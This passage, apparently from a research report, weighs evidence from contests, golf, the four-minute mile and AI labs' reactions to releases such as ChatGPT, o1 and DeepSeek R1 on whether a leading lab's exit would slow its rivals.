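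The 5% figure needs some caution because Lemus and Marshall sorted teams by where they finished. A team that responds to a leap by working harder is more likely to end up in the top ten, so this sorting partly selects the teams that responded. Teams at the front may also have worked harder after a jump in score either because they saw what was possible or because they had lost their place, and the result does not distinguish between these reasons.

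Every Kaggle contest shows a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall had no contests without one for comparison. They instead estimated a model of how teams decide when to stop, and simulated the same contests with rivals' scores hidden. Hiding the scores cut submissions by 21% and lowered the best score by 1.7%. The loss came from strong teams, which stopped too early because they could not see how much more work they needed to do. About a fifth of the contests produced a better top score without the leaderboard. The leaderboard helped most when submissions were expensive relative to the prize, and when strong teams' scores varied so much that the lead changed often.

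The model leaves out the feasibility signal. Its players already know what scores a team of their ability is likely to get, so they learn only their standing from the leaderboard. If teams in real contests also learn what scores are possible, the benefit of seeing the top score could be larger than in the simulation.

Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They split 220 University of Illinois students into 44 ten-day contests of five people, each with a $50 gift card for the best solution to a simple prediction problem. A random half of the contests had a leaderboard. Those contests received about 39 submissions each, compared with about 8 in the others, and their best scores were higher by about 30% of the average.

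The large gap does not measure the effect of a leader, because the students without a leaderboard received no feedback, not even their own scores. Someone who can't tell whether an attempt worked has little reason to make another. The simulation is the better comparison because its players still see their own scores.

Even so, hiding the leaderboard removes every rival's score, whereas an exit removes only one. If the leader has 0.90 and the second team has 0.89, deleting the leader's entry barely changes what the others can see. The 21% is therefore closer to an upper limit on what the remaining competitors would lose through missing information than to an estimate of *d*. The loss would be nearer that limit if the leader had been far ahead.

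### Golf with and without Tiger Woods

Tiger Woods was so dominant in the 2000s that other golfers were much less likely to win a tournament if he entered it. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), the economist Jennifer Brown compares their scores in tournaments with and without him. Her data cover the American professional tour from 1999 to 2010, according to PsyPost's *Tiger Woods superstar status hobbled the competition*.

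Other golfers scored about 0.8 strokes worse over a four-round tournament when Tiger Woods was playing. According to Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse*, the effect was strongest for the top-ranked players, who were competing with him for the largest prizes. An abstract of Brown's earlier draft, quoted in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*, reports no effect on less skilled players.

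Woods favoured prestigious tournaments, which often use difficult courses, so his rivals might have scored worse there even without him. But course difficulty does not easily explain why the effect grew when Woods was winning and disappeared during his slumps. Brown found no sign that rivals were taking bigger risks to catch him, and no statistically significant evidence that he intimidated them. She concludes, according to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons*, that they tried less hard.

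Brown's finding of a discouragement effect in golf is disputed. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) used the tour's near-random assignment of playing partners and found that golfers paired with Woods did no worse than others. This counts against intimidation but not against Brown's explanation, because Woods reduces every competitor's chance of winning, whether or not they play alongside him. Connolly and Rendleman challenged the result more directly, reworking Brown's analysis and concluding that the evidence for a superstar effect did not hold up.

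The effect, if it exists, is small as a share of output. A good professional needs about 280 strokes for four rounds, so 0.8 strokes is about 0.3%. It mattered for prize money because golfers finish so close together. According to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), Brown calculated that Woods would have won $48.4 million instead of $54.5 million between 1999 and 2006 if his rivals had played as well as they did without him. A study of who wins can therefore find a large effect where a study of total progress would find almost none, and *d* concerns total progress.

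The best golfers put in less effort when Woods played, while the best Kaggle teams worked harder when someone took a large lead. The two findings are compatible if effort depends on how much the leader changes a competitor's chances. Weak golfers had little chance of winning even without Woods, but his presence greatly reduced the chances of strong golfers. On Kaggle the lead changes hands, and a strong team that loses it can often win it back. So Brown's result supports a negative *d*, in which rivals improve after the leader exits, only if that leader was as hard to catch as Woods at his best.

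### The four-minute mile

On 6 May 1954 Roger Bannister ran a mile in 3 minutes 59.4 seconds, the first official time under four minutes. According to the popular story, people had believed this was impossible, and once Bannister had shown otherwise, dozens of runners did it within a year. If so, his record would have helped them only by showing that it could be done, since a time reveals nothing about method.

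The records do not fit the story. In the twelve months after Bannister's run, only one other man broke four minutes, the Australian John Landy, who ran 3:58.0 in Finland 46 days later. Three more did so in a single race in London in May 1955, bringing the total to five by the end of that year. Before Bannister's run, the record had been within a second and a half of four minutes since 1945, and Bannister, Landy and the American Wes Santee were all openly trying to run a mile in under four minutes.

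| Date | Runner | World record |
|---|---|---|
| October 1931 | Jules Ladoumègue | 4:09.2 |
| August 1937 | Sydney Wooderson | 4:06.4 |
| July 1945 | Gunder Hägg | 4:01.4 |
| May 1954 | Roger Bannister | 3:59.4 |
| June 1954 | John Landy | 3:58.0 |
| July 1957 | Derek Ibbotson | 3:57.2 |
| August 1958 | Herb Elliott | 3:54.5 |

These are selected records. The mile record fell by 0.57 seconds a year between 1931 and 1945, and by 0.53 seconds a year between 1945 and 1958. It fell about twice as fast in the four years after Bannister's 1954 run, but it had not changed in the nine years before it, so runners were returning to the old trend.

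Some evidence does suggest that Bannister's race helped his rivals by showing that a mile could be run in under four minutes. Landy had run about 4:02 several times before May 1954 and then improved by four seconds. Santee ran 4:00.6 within a month of Bannister's race, nearly two seconds faster than his best from the year before. But Landy had also moved from Australian tracks to a fast Finnish one, where Chris Chataway, one of Bannister's pacemakers, pushed him for most of the race. Santee never broke four minutes, although he knew it could be done. The clearest influence was on Bannister himself, who knew that Landy and Santee were close and did not want to wait. That kind of competitive pressure does not depend on anyone having already run the time.

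The nine-year gap before Bannister's race is more relevant to a leader's exit than the race itself. Between 1942 and 1945 two Swedes, Hägg and Arne Andersson, took turns breaking the mile record and lowered it by five seconds. In 1946 the Swedish authorities banned both for accepting payments. Other runners knew that 4:01.4 was possible, and the two men's places at the top were open, but nobody beat that time until Bannister did in 1954. This delay does not show that the others slowed down. The war had interrupted training outside neutral Sweden, so the remaining runners started far behind, and the ban may have removed only the Swedes' own share of progress.

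### From small contests to AI labs

The stakes in these studies range from a few dollars to several million, and the size of the prize affects how long a trailing competitor persists. A student who keeps investing when two points behind loses cents, while a company that trains a large model and finishes third can lose billions, so one might expect the company to quit sooner. But the loser of an experimental race gets nothing, while the third-best AI lab still has paying customers. The income it expects from them is a reason to continue that the students did not have.

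The contests also hold constant some things that an AI lab's exit would change. A golf tournament pays out the same prize money whether or not Woods enters, and his rivals can try harder right away. AI labs would first have to find the chips to serve a departed lab's customers, so how fast golfers might fill a gap is weak evidence of how fast labs could. Teams in a contest also know when the last submission is due. The AI race has no such deadline, and Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues found that the time horizon affected how much trailing players invested.

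The number of competitors also matters. Each laboratory race had two players, so losing one would leave no competition. A typical Kaggle contest had hundreds of teams, so losing one would seldom be noticed. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen serious contenders, so the effect of one leaving probably lies between the two, and nearer to the laboratory result if only one rival is close to the leader.

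A Kaggle team can decide for itself whether to carry on, usually using one person's evenings, but an AI lab needs outsiders to keep funding it. A leader's success or departure can change how willing investors are to fund its rivals. None of these studies includes outside funders, so they miss one way a leader could speed up the whole field or its departure could slow it.

Competitors in these experiments and contests also have almost nothing to copy. Kaggle's leaderboard shows scores but not the methods behind them, and golfers cannot reproduce Tiger Woods's shots by watching him. Only the Montreal races let players gain from a rival's work, and the gain was a fixed extra point. Trailing AI labs that copy the leader would lose more from its exit than these contestants would, even if its presence had also been discouraging them.

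## How AI labs reacted to ChatGPT and later breakthrough releases

AI releases since 2022 offer more direct evidence than any contest on whether the leading lab sets the pace for its rivals, but there is no control group. Each case therefore depends on a judgement about what rivals would have done without ChatGPT or a later breakthrough.

Timing helps with that judgement. A lab can bring forward the launch of a finished product within days, but training a new frontier model takes months. If a lab launches a better model three weeks after a rival's release, it must have been training that model already, and the rival's release changed at most the launch date.

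It also matters where the effort came from. Labs usually respond to a rival with staff and chips they already have. Reassigning an engineer from an advertising project to a chatbot only moves effort, while extra chips, longer working weeks and recruits from other industries add to it. Moved effort can still speed up the field if it goes from unrelated work into frontier research, but *d* hardly changes if it goes into a better app.

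### ChatGPT and Google's code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had already been selling similar models to software developers, and earlier that year it had published its method for training them to follow instructions. Rivals learned from the release that a very large number of people wanted to talk to such a model, even one that often got things wrong.

Google already had a chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in 2021. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that without OpenAI the company would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He explained that it still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. In the same remarks, which NDTV reported, he gave OpenAI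 credit for going first and recalled that YouTube had surprised Google in 2006, when Google was working on video search.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was harsher, saying in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* that Google "messed up" by underinvesting and was too scared to release a chatbot because chatbots "say dumb things". His account implies a longer delay than Pichai's, because a company that held back out of caution, rather than to finish a few more months of work, might have kept waiting until somebody else took the risk. Pichai also has an obvious reason to say that Google was nearly ready.

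Google reacted within three weeks. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* cites a New York Times report that Pichai had "upended" the work of several groups and that Google had reassigned staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to AI products until its May conference. Someone in management reportedly declared a "code red". Pichai later said he had not used the phrase himself, but Fortune (2023) notes that he did not deny the declaration. The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that Google wanted generative AI in every major service with more than a billion users within months, and a New York Times report that it planned more than 20 AI products that year.

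On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA and was at first available only to "trusted testers" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). So Google first responded by speeding up the release of a model it already had. The people who worked on it came from other teams, including the one responsible for catching the problems that had kept the chatbot in the lab.

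The later effects on Google's research are harder to judge. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had been training large models separately. The merged group released the first Gemini model in December 2023. Pooling the two teams' chips and researchers on one model probably sped up Google's frontier research, and it is hard to imagine Google merging them so soon without ChatGPT. But the merger also ended some projects, and Google did not take a clear lead until Gemini 3, almost three years after ChatGPT.

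OpenAI may itself have been reacting to a rival when it released ChatGPT. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which carries reporting by Reuters, cites four unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. According to their account, chief executive Sam Altman heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to build one as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

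If the account is right, a rumour brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. OpenAI could prepare it in two weeks because it already had the model, and a co-founder, John Schulman, had been working separately on a chat interface. The rumour apparently did not change the release date of GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022 and still came out in March 2023.

OpenAI also felt pressure from Anthropic, which was well behind it. Anthropic was a small company with no product and had not released its early version of Claude, but a lab can fear being beaten to a launch even by a rival that trails it. If OpenAI had closed in early November 2022, Anthropic and Google would probably each have launched a chatbot during 2023, and the public would have waited some months longer. The effect on research could have been larger, because ChatGPT's popularity changed how much money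 the whole field could raise.

### o1 and the race to copy it

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Unlike ChatGPT, it was a technical advance. OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, its main model at the time. It also published a chart in which accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. This gave rivals an unusually clear sign of what was feasible, because it showed two new ways of turning computing power into ability.

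Other developers released reasoning models of their own soon afterwards.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1's preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
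| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

These are release dates, and a release does not always match the model it follows. The best-documented match is R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes it as broadly level with o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the two as comparable on a number of benchmarks. The replication lag is 130 days from the o1 preview, or 46 from the full version, which OpenAI released on 5 December. It is longer if counted from the first rumours. Reuters reported on OpenAI's reasoning project, under the names Q* and Strawberry, in November 2023 and July 2024, so rivals had a weak signal well before the preview.

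Even 130 days is short for a company starting from nothing, but several rivals had already been working on related methods. In February 2024, seven months before the preview of o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. In July, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which was trained with reinforcement learning to write formal proofs, helped reach a silver-medal score on that year's Mathematical Olympiad problems. In August, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind published a study of how to use extra computing power when a model answers. After R1 came out, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, who had little to gain by crediting a rival, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

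The best evidence that a feasibility signal itself changed a rival's research concerns Anthropic. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Amodei redirected researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success, Daily Sabah reports. These researchers already worked at Anthropic, but moving them within frontier research to a method with better returns can speed up the field as much as hiring can.

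Labs could also learn from published methods. OpenAI published no training recipe for o1, so published methods cannot explain the models that came out in 2024. They explain much more after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and described how it had trained the model. Within days, a Berkeley group reproduced the central result on a small arithmetic puzzle for about $30 of computing. The method therefore spread through a follower that published its work, and it would have become public at about the same time even if OpenAI had disappeared the day after announcing o1.

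Staff who changed labs may also have brought a sense of what was working. Schulman, an expert in reinforcement learning, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, a month before OpenAI previewed o1. But there is no public evidence of what he or anyone else passed on, and Anthropic reportedly changed direction after o1's success.

Training on a rival's outputs is the most disputed way for labs to learn from each other. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason, which made o1 hard to distil. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later wrote in *Nature* that it had not done so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages it used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

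Distillation works when the reasoning is visible. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight Alibaba model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning collected from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. This shows that a follower can use little compute to reach a level others have already reached, but not that it could go beyond that level this way.

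A lab that can test an idea cheaply depends less on a leader's success to show that the idea works. According to Taboga, DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning, the stage that trained it to reason, at about $294,000, and the cost of training its base model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Both figures are disputed and come mostly from DeepSeek itself. If they are even roughly right, a company that already had a good base model could test this kind of training for about a twentieth of what the base model had cost.

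In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that several companies could then produce reasoning models because the method was at the beginning of its scaling curve, so anyone with a strong pretrained model could get large gains for little money. If so, another lab would have found those gains before long without o1. Judging by the dates, I think rivals' reasoning models would have come some months later. The delay might have been as long as a year for a lab such as Anthropic, which changed course because of o1, and shorter for DeepSeek, which had its own algorithm and was testing it cheaply.

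### DeepSeek R1 and pressure from behind

R1 copied o1's capabilities at a much lower price. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and $2.19 per million tokens of output. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for the preview of o1, about 27 times as much. Anyone could also download and run R1, and it showed its reasoning, which Taboga says was unusual at the time.

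OpenAI already had its next models ready when R1 came out. It had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month earlier, on 20 December 2024, and had promised a smaller version, o3-mini, by about the end of January. On 27 January, with R1 at the top of the app charts, Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". It launched o3-mini on 31 January, roughly on schedule, and let people use it for free. A week later it began to show users more of the model's reasoning.

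Within weeks, R1 had changed what OpenAI offered for free and what it let users see. Altman described moving releases forward, which a company can do only with what it has already made. There is no comparable evidence that o3 or its successors reached a given level of ability sooner because of R1.

A slower response came in August 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Taboga treats the American open-weight releases as partly an answer to R1. OpenAI's two models were weaker than its best, so they did more to give followers a better starting point than to advance the frontier.

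The pattern repeated in 2026 with a second Chinese model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Taboga, the American companies responded with rapid product releases, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out within days. Training such a model takes longer than that, so some observers suspected that the labs had been holding finished models back, though nobody has confirmed this. If they had, pressure from K3 led them to release those models sooner.

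K3 also provides a test of gap-filling. Demand for it exceeded Moonshot's computing power for serving customers, and the company had to temporarily pause new subscriptions. One would expect such a shortage if a leader closed and its customers all moved to a rival at once, but Moonshot had one even though no leader had closed.

Both episodes are evidence that competitive pressure on AI labs does not come only from the leader. Even a Chinese company that trails by months can create it, so the remaining labs would be unlikely to ease off if the leader left.

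### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

By late 2025 OpenAI was reacting to Google, the reverse of 2022. Google released Gemini 3 in November and put it into Search and many of its other products on the first day. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" of his own in a memo to employees, to put more resources into improving ChatGPT. Goldman, summarising The Information's account of the memo, writes that OpenAI would delay other projects, including its plans for advertising.

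The memo also said that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. This model appears to have been GPT-5.2, which was released on 11 December according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. OpenAI must have trained it before the memo, and very probably before seeing Gemini 3. The Verge reported at the time that OpenAI had moved the launch up from later in December. If so, the public got GPT-5.2 perhaps two weeks sooner because of Gemini 3.

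The rest of OpenAI's response was to move engineers from building an advertising system to working on ChatGPT. This postponed advertising, but OpenAI's plans to sell it were public again by February 2026. The move did not obviously add to frontier research. A better chat product helps OpenAI keep its users (800 million a week at the time, compared with 650 million a month for Gemini), but it brings the next model closer only through the money it earns.

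A code red can add effort if people work longer. Goldman guesses that OpenAI's staff might have to cancel their winter plans, as Google's probably did in 2022. If every researcher at a lab works 20% more hours for eight weeks and then returns to normal, the lab's research hours for the year rise by about 3%, less whatever it loses to tiredness afterwards. Such emergencies cannot explain a lasting difference in pace unless they recur constantly, and a company that is always in an emergency will start to lose people. Dozens of top OpenAI researchers had already left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Those departures also moved effort from one lab to another within the field.

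### Anthropic's lead in coding

Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and run software on a user's computer, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, less than two months later, and Google released one in June. Rivals thus had similar products within four months, but matching the underlying model is harder. After Anthropic released a powerful update in late 2025, Claude Code took a clear lead with programmers and their employers.

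OpenAI's larger reaction came in March 2026, more than a year after Claude Code had shown that such a tool was possible. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" at a company-wide meeting and said that OpenAI could not "miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests". Altman and Chen were choosing lower-priority work to cut. The company had divided its effort among a video generator called Sora, a web browser, hardware and shopping features, and former employees said computing power shifted unpredictably between teams. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) took the change of plan as a sign of where the real money in AI lay.

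The delay suggests that knowing the product was feasible was not enough to make OpenAI act. It acted when Anthropic was winning customers. OpenAI had begun to catch up before Simo's speech. By then, Codex had more than two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, a new model aimed at professional work.

Google followed a similar course. Its researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than their own, according to The Decoder, and the company set up a "strike team" to work on long and complex programming tasks, with Brin directly involved. He wrote in an internal memo that Google must urgently close the gap and "turn our models into primary developers" of code. Woo reports in *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team* that Google reorganised the team some months later and asked it to change how the company trains its models.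 That request concerned Google's research rather than its launch dates or prices.

Some of the competition was purely commercial. In June 2026 OpenAI offered companies two months of free Codex use and a one-click tool for switching from rival products. Anthropic responded within hours by raising Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% until 13 July, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that at Rippling, a software company, Anthropic's models did 57% of the engineers' AI coding work in May and OpenAI's did 16%, but OpenAI's later overtook Anthropic's. Discounts like these may temporarily slow research by using chips that researchers need.

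OpenAI's decision to close Sora matters more for the pace of the field. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did this to free computing power for training and running other models. If a lab that uses 50 chips for frontier research moved 5 more over from video generation, that 10% increase would make its research about 5% faster in Gan's calibration. If two labs that each do a quarter of the field's work did this in response to Anthropic, the field would speed up by about 2.5%.

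The same calculation gives a value for *d*. If Anthropic, with a share of 0.3, left and both labs moved the chips back, the remaining labs as a group would slow by between 3% and 4%. The two labs probably wouldn't move all the chips back, since companies would still pay well for coding tools. This invented example shows how a visible and expensive reaction by two large companies can amount to a small pacesetter effect.

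The effect could be larger than this because coding tools also speed up AI research. A lab that switches from video to coding agents gets better assistants for its own researchers, and Brin seems to present this as the goal in his memo. This fits Zarkesh's accusation that Anthropic pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI. But both labs had their own reasons to do so. Altman had said in October 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026, which would have required strong coding agents regardless of what Anthropic sold. Anthropic's success probably determined how soon OpenAI gave up its other projects, but had less influence on its direction.

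### How far behind the followers are

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, he expects OpenAI to follow soon, and vice versa. The gap between the top American labs is now often too small to measure in months. Several groups have estimated how far behind the more distant followers are, most of which are Chinese or develop open-weight models.

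Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and counts how many months a follower takes to match the leader's earlier score. *How far behind are open models?* instead uses 17 separate benchmarks, grouped by whether their questions are public or private.

| Comparison | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
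| Open-weight behind closed models, earlier estimate | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight behind closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese behind American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

The private benchmarks probably measure the gap more accurately, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and so look closer to the leader than they are. The gap on the private benchmarks was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, which is a reason not to treat R1's 130-day lag as typical. The method behind o1 was also new, cheap and already partly known to others, and few advances are so easy to follow in all these ways.

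A seven-month gap does not show how much of a Chinese lab's ability is homegrown, in tilmanr and Schaeffer's terms. A lab that copies American models and one that does the same research with fewer chips could both trail steadily for years. Observers could tell the two apart only if the leaders slowed down, because the independent lab would then overtake them.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examined scores across the whole field, using data from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. AI developers improved more in the categories where they trailed competitors. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and its followers shrank, although developers kept their particular strengths.

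This looks like followers responding to a leader by moving effort to their weak spots, as OpenAI and Google did with coding, but the same pattern would appear if labs ignored their rivals. A lab that is weak in mathematics has easier improvements left to make there than a stronger lab does, and Raman and colleagues show in their model that such diminishing returns can produce convergence. A lab that scores badly in one category partly through bad luck will also tend to score better next time.

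Their model also implies that a leader's exit can change how much its rivals gain from improving. Each developer wants to win as many comparisons as possible, averaged over its rivals, and a small improvement wins the most extra comparisons against a rival of equal strength. Suppose a lab has two rivals in coding, one level with it and one that beats it 88% of the time. With the usual formula for such comparisons, each unit of improvement is worth 0.25 against the level rival and 0.105 against the stronger one, or about 0.18 on average. If the stronger rival leaves, the average rises to 0.25, and the lab gains 41% more from improving. If the level rival leaves instead, the lab gains 41% less. The lab's effort would change by less than 41% in either case, because each further improvement is harder than the last.

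## Investment before and after a leader's breakthrough

When a rival surprises a lab, the lab first responds with the staff and chips it already has. Hiring more people and buying more chips takes money from a parent company or outside investors. A leader's breakthrough could make that money easier to get, because it shows that a large model can win customers and makes the people who control the funding afraid of missing out. The effects of higher spending would also last longer than a code red, since servers have a useful life of about six years.

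### Spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

The table gives each company's cash spending on property and equipment by calendar year, in billions of dollars, from its financial filings. Most of the recent spending has been on data centres and the chips inside them, but Amazon's figures also include warehouses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the forecasts for 2026 that the companies had given by the end of October.

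| | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | 24 | 17 | 15 | 69 | |
| 2020 | 18 | 22 | 40 | 15 | 95 | +38% |
| 2021 | 23 | 25 | 61 | 19 | 127 | +34% |
| 2022 (ChatGPT released 30 November) | 25 | 31 | 64 | 31 | 151 | +19% |
| 2023 | 35 | 32 | 53 | 27 | 147 | −3% |
| 2024 | 56 | 53 | 83 | 37 | 228 | +55% |
| 2025 | 83 | 91 | 132 | 70 | 376 | +65% |
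| 2026 (forecast) | 170 | 195–205 | 220 | 135–145 | 720–740 | about +75% |

The forecasts for Microsoft and Meta include leased equipment. Measured the same way, the four companies' spending in 2025 was about $410 billion, and the last percentage uses that figure.

Spending did not rise in the year after ChatGPT. Growth picked up in 2024, but how spending compares with the earlier trend depends on whether Amazon is included. The four companies' total grew by 30% a year between 2019 and 2022. At that rate it would have reached $331 billion in 2025. Actual spending was 10% below this trend in 2024 and 14% above it in 2025. But Amazon's warehouse building during the pandemic inflates the trend. The other three companies' combined spending grew by 19% a year before ChatGPT, and it was 18% above that trend in 2024 and 66% above it in 2025.

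The companies' quarterly filings show that they increased spending at different times. Microsoft's spending rose by about a third between the first and second quarters of 2023. Alphabet's rose from $6.9 billion in the second quarter to $11.0 billion in the fourth. Amazon's did not pass its late-2022 level until the spring of 2024, and Meta's did not do so until the end of that year. Competitive pressure explains this order fairly well, because ChatGPT threatened Google's search business more directly than it threatened online shopping or social media.

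Microsoft moved first, but it was OpenAI's main investor and supplier, so its early spending was largely for the leader. Amazon and Alphabet also own stakes in Anthropic and rent chips to it. Part of what looks like rivals' spending therefore pays for the leading labs' computing power and belongs in *s*, not *d*.

### What share prices show

Investors react to a release within days, long before a company can build anything. In an event study, a researcher compares how far a share price moved around some news with how far it would have moved anyway. Suppose a share usually moves by 1.5% when the market moves by 1%. If the market falls by 2% around the news and the share falls by 7%, the expected fall was 3%, and the researcher attributes the remaining 4%, called the abnormal return, to the news. Averaging over many events lets the effects of unrelated news cancel out.

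AI releases are hard to study because they leak in advance and come close together. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, using a window of 15 trading days on each side of each one. Many windows overlapped, so he let a single date count towards several releases when estimating the average movement for each day of the window. He also subtracted the general trend. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open-weight ones. One explanation he considers is that open models lead more firms to borrow to invest. He found the movements in technology shares too noisy to conclude much from them.

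Research on ChatGPT mostly concerns companies that might use AI. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured how much of each American company's work generative AI could do. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a portfolio that bought the companies with the highest share of such work and bet against those with the lowest earned 5%. So investors thought the technology was valuable, which would make it easier for any lab to raise money. The result does not show how they revalued OpenAI's rivals.

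The evidence on Google is mixed. UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market* reports that investors first saw Alphabet as a potential loser, before its shares joined a rally in which Nvidia's rose by 150%. On 8 February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Reuters pointed out a mistake in an advertisement for Bard. A fall of that size puts pressure on managers to spend, but it followed Google's own error, not a new release from OpenAI.

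Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter. Around 29 releases by frontier labs, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or by 0.9% after allowing for other common influences on returns. The response to releases by other developers was weaker. The most exposed companies also outperformed by 0.34% a week in weeks without a frontier release, compared with 0.60% across all weeks. Investors therefore seem to learn about AI's prospects continually, which makes any single leader's announcements less important. The 0.9% difference is only weakly statistically significant, and the ranking covers all kinds of listed companies, including retailers.

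The clearest reactions to a rival's model followed DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Taboga compared share prices over 24–27 January 2025, when investors absorbed the news about R1, with those over 15–17 July 2026, around the release of K3.

| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
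| OpenAI (futures on its shares) | not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures on its shares) | not available | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not available | −35.1% |

Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value after R1's release, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Investors thought that if a lab could train such a model for a few million dollars, companies would need fewer chips than they had planned to buy. K3 sold at close to frontier prices, so investors worried about competition instead, and two Chinese labs that sold similar models and had no other large business lost the most. Moonshot, meanwhile, was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

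These are raw price changes, and Taboga does not treat them as causal estimates. Earnings reports in both periods and the renewed escalation of the US–Iran war in July 2026 may also have moved prices. Still, the two episodes suggest that a breakthrough can make it harder for rivals to raise money. They also show that a share price is a poor guide to later spending. The R1 sell-off implied that hardware purchases would fall, but the four companies in the table spent 65% more that year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

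Studying a withdrawal would come closer to showing what happens when a leader exits. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, and Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to the technology did roughly 9% worse than those of less exposed ones. But these companies used ChatGPT rather than competing with it, and it remained available elsewhere. A better test may be June 2026, when the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI*. A researcher could compare how shares in Alphabet and the Chinese labs performed while investors expected Anthropic's models to stay off the market with how they performed when the models returned.

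### New labs and their backers

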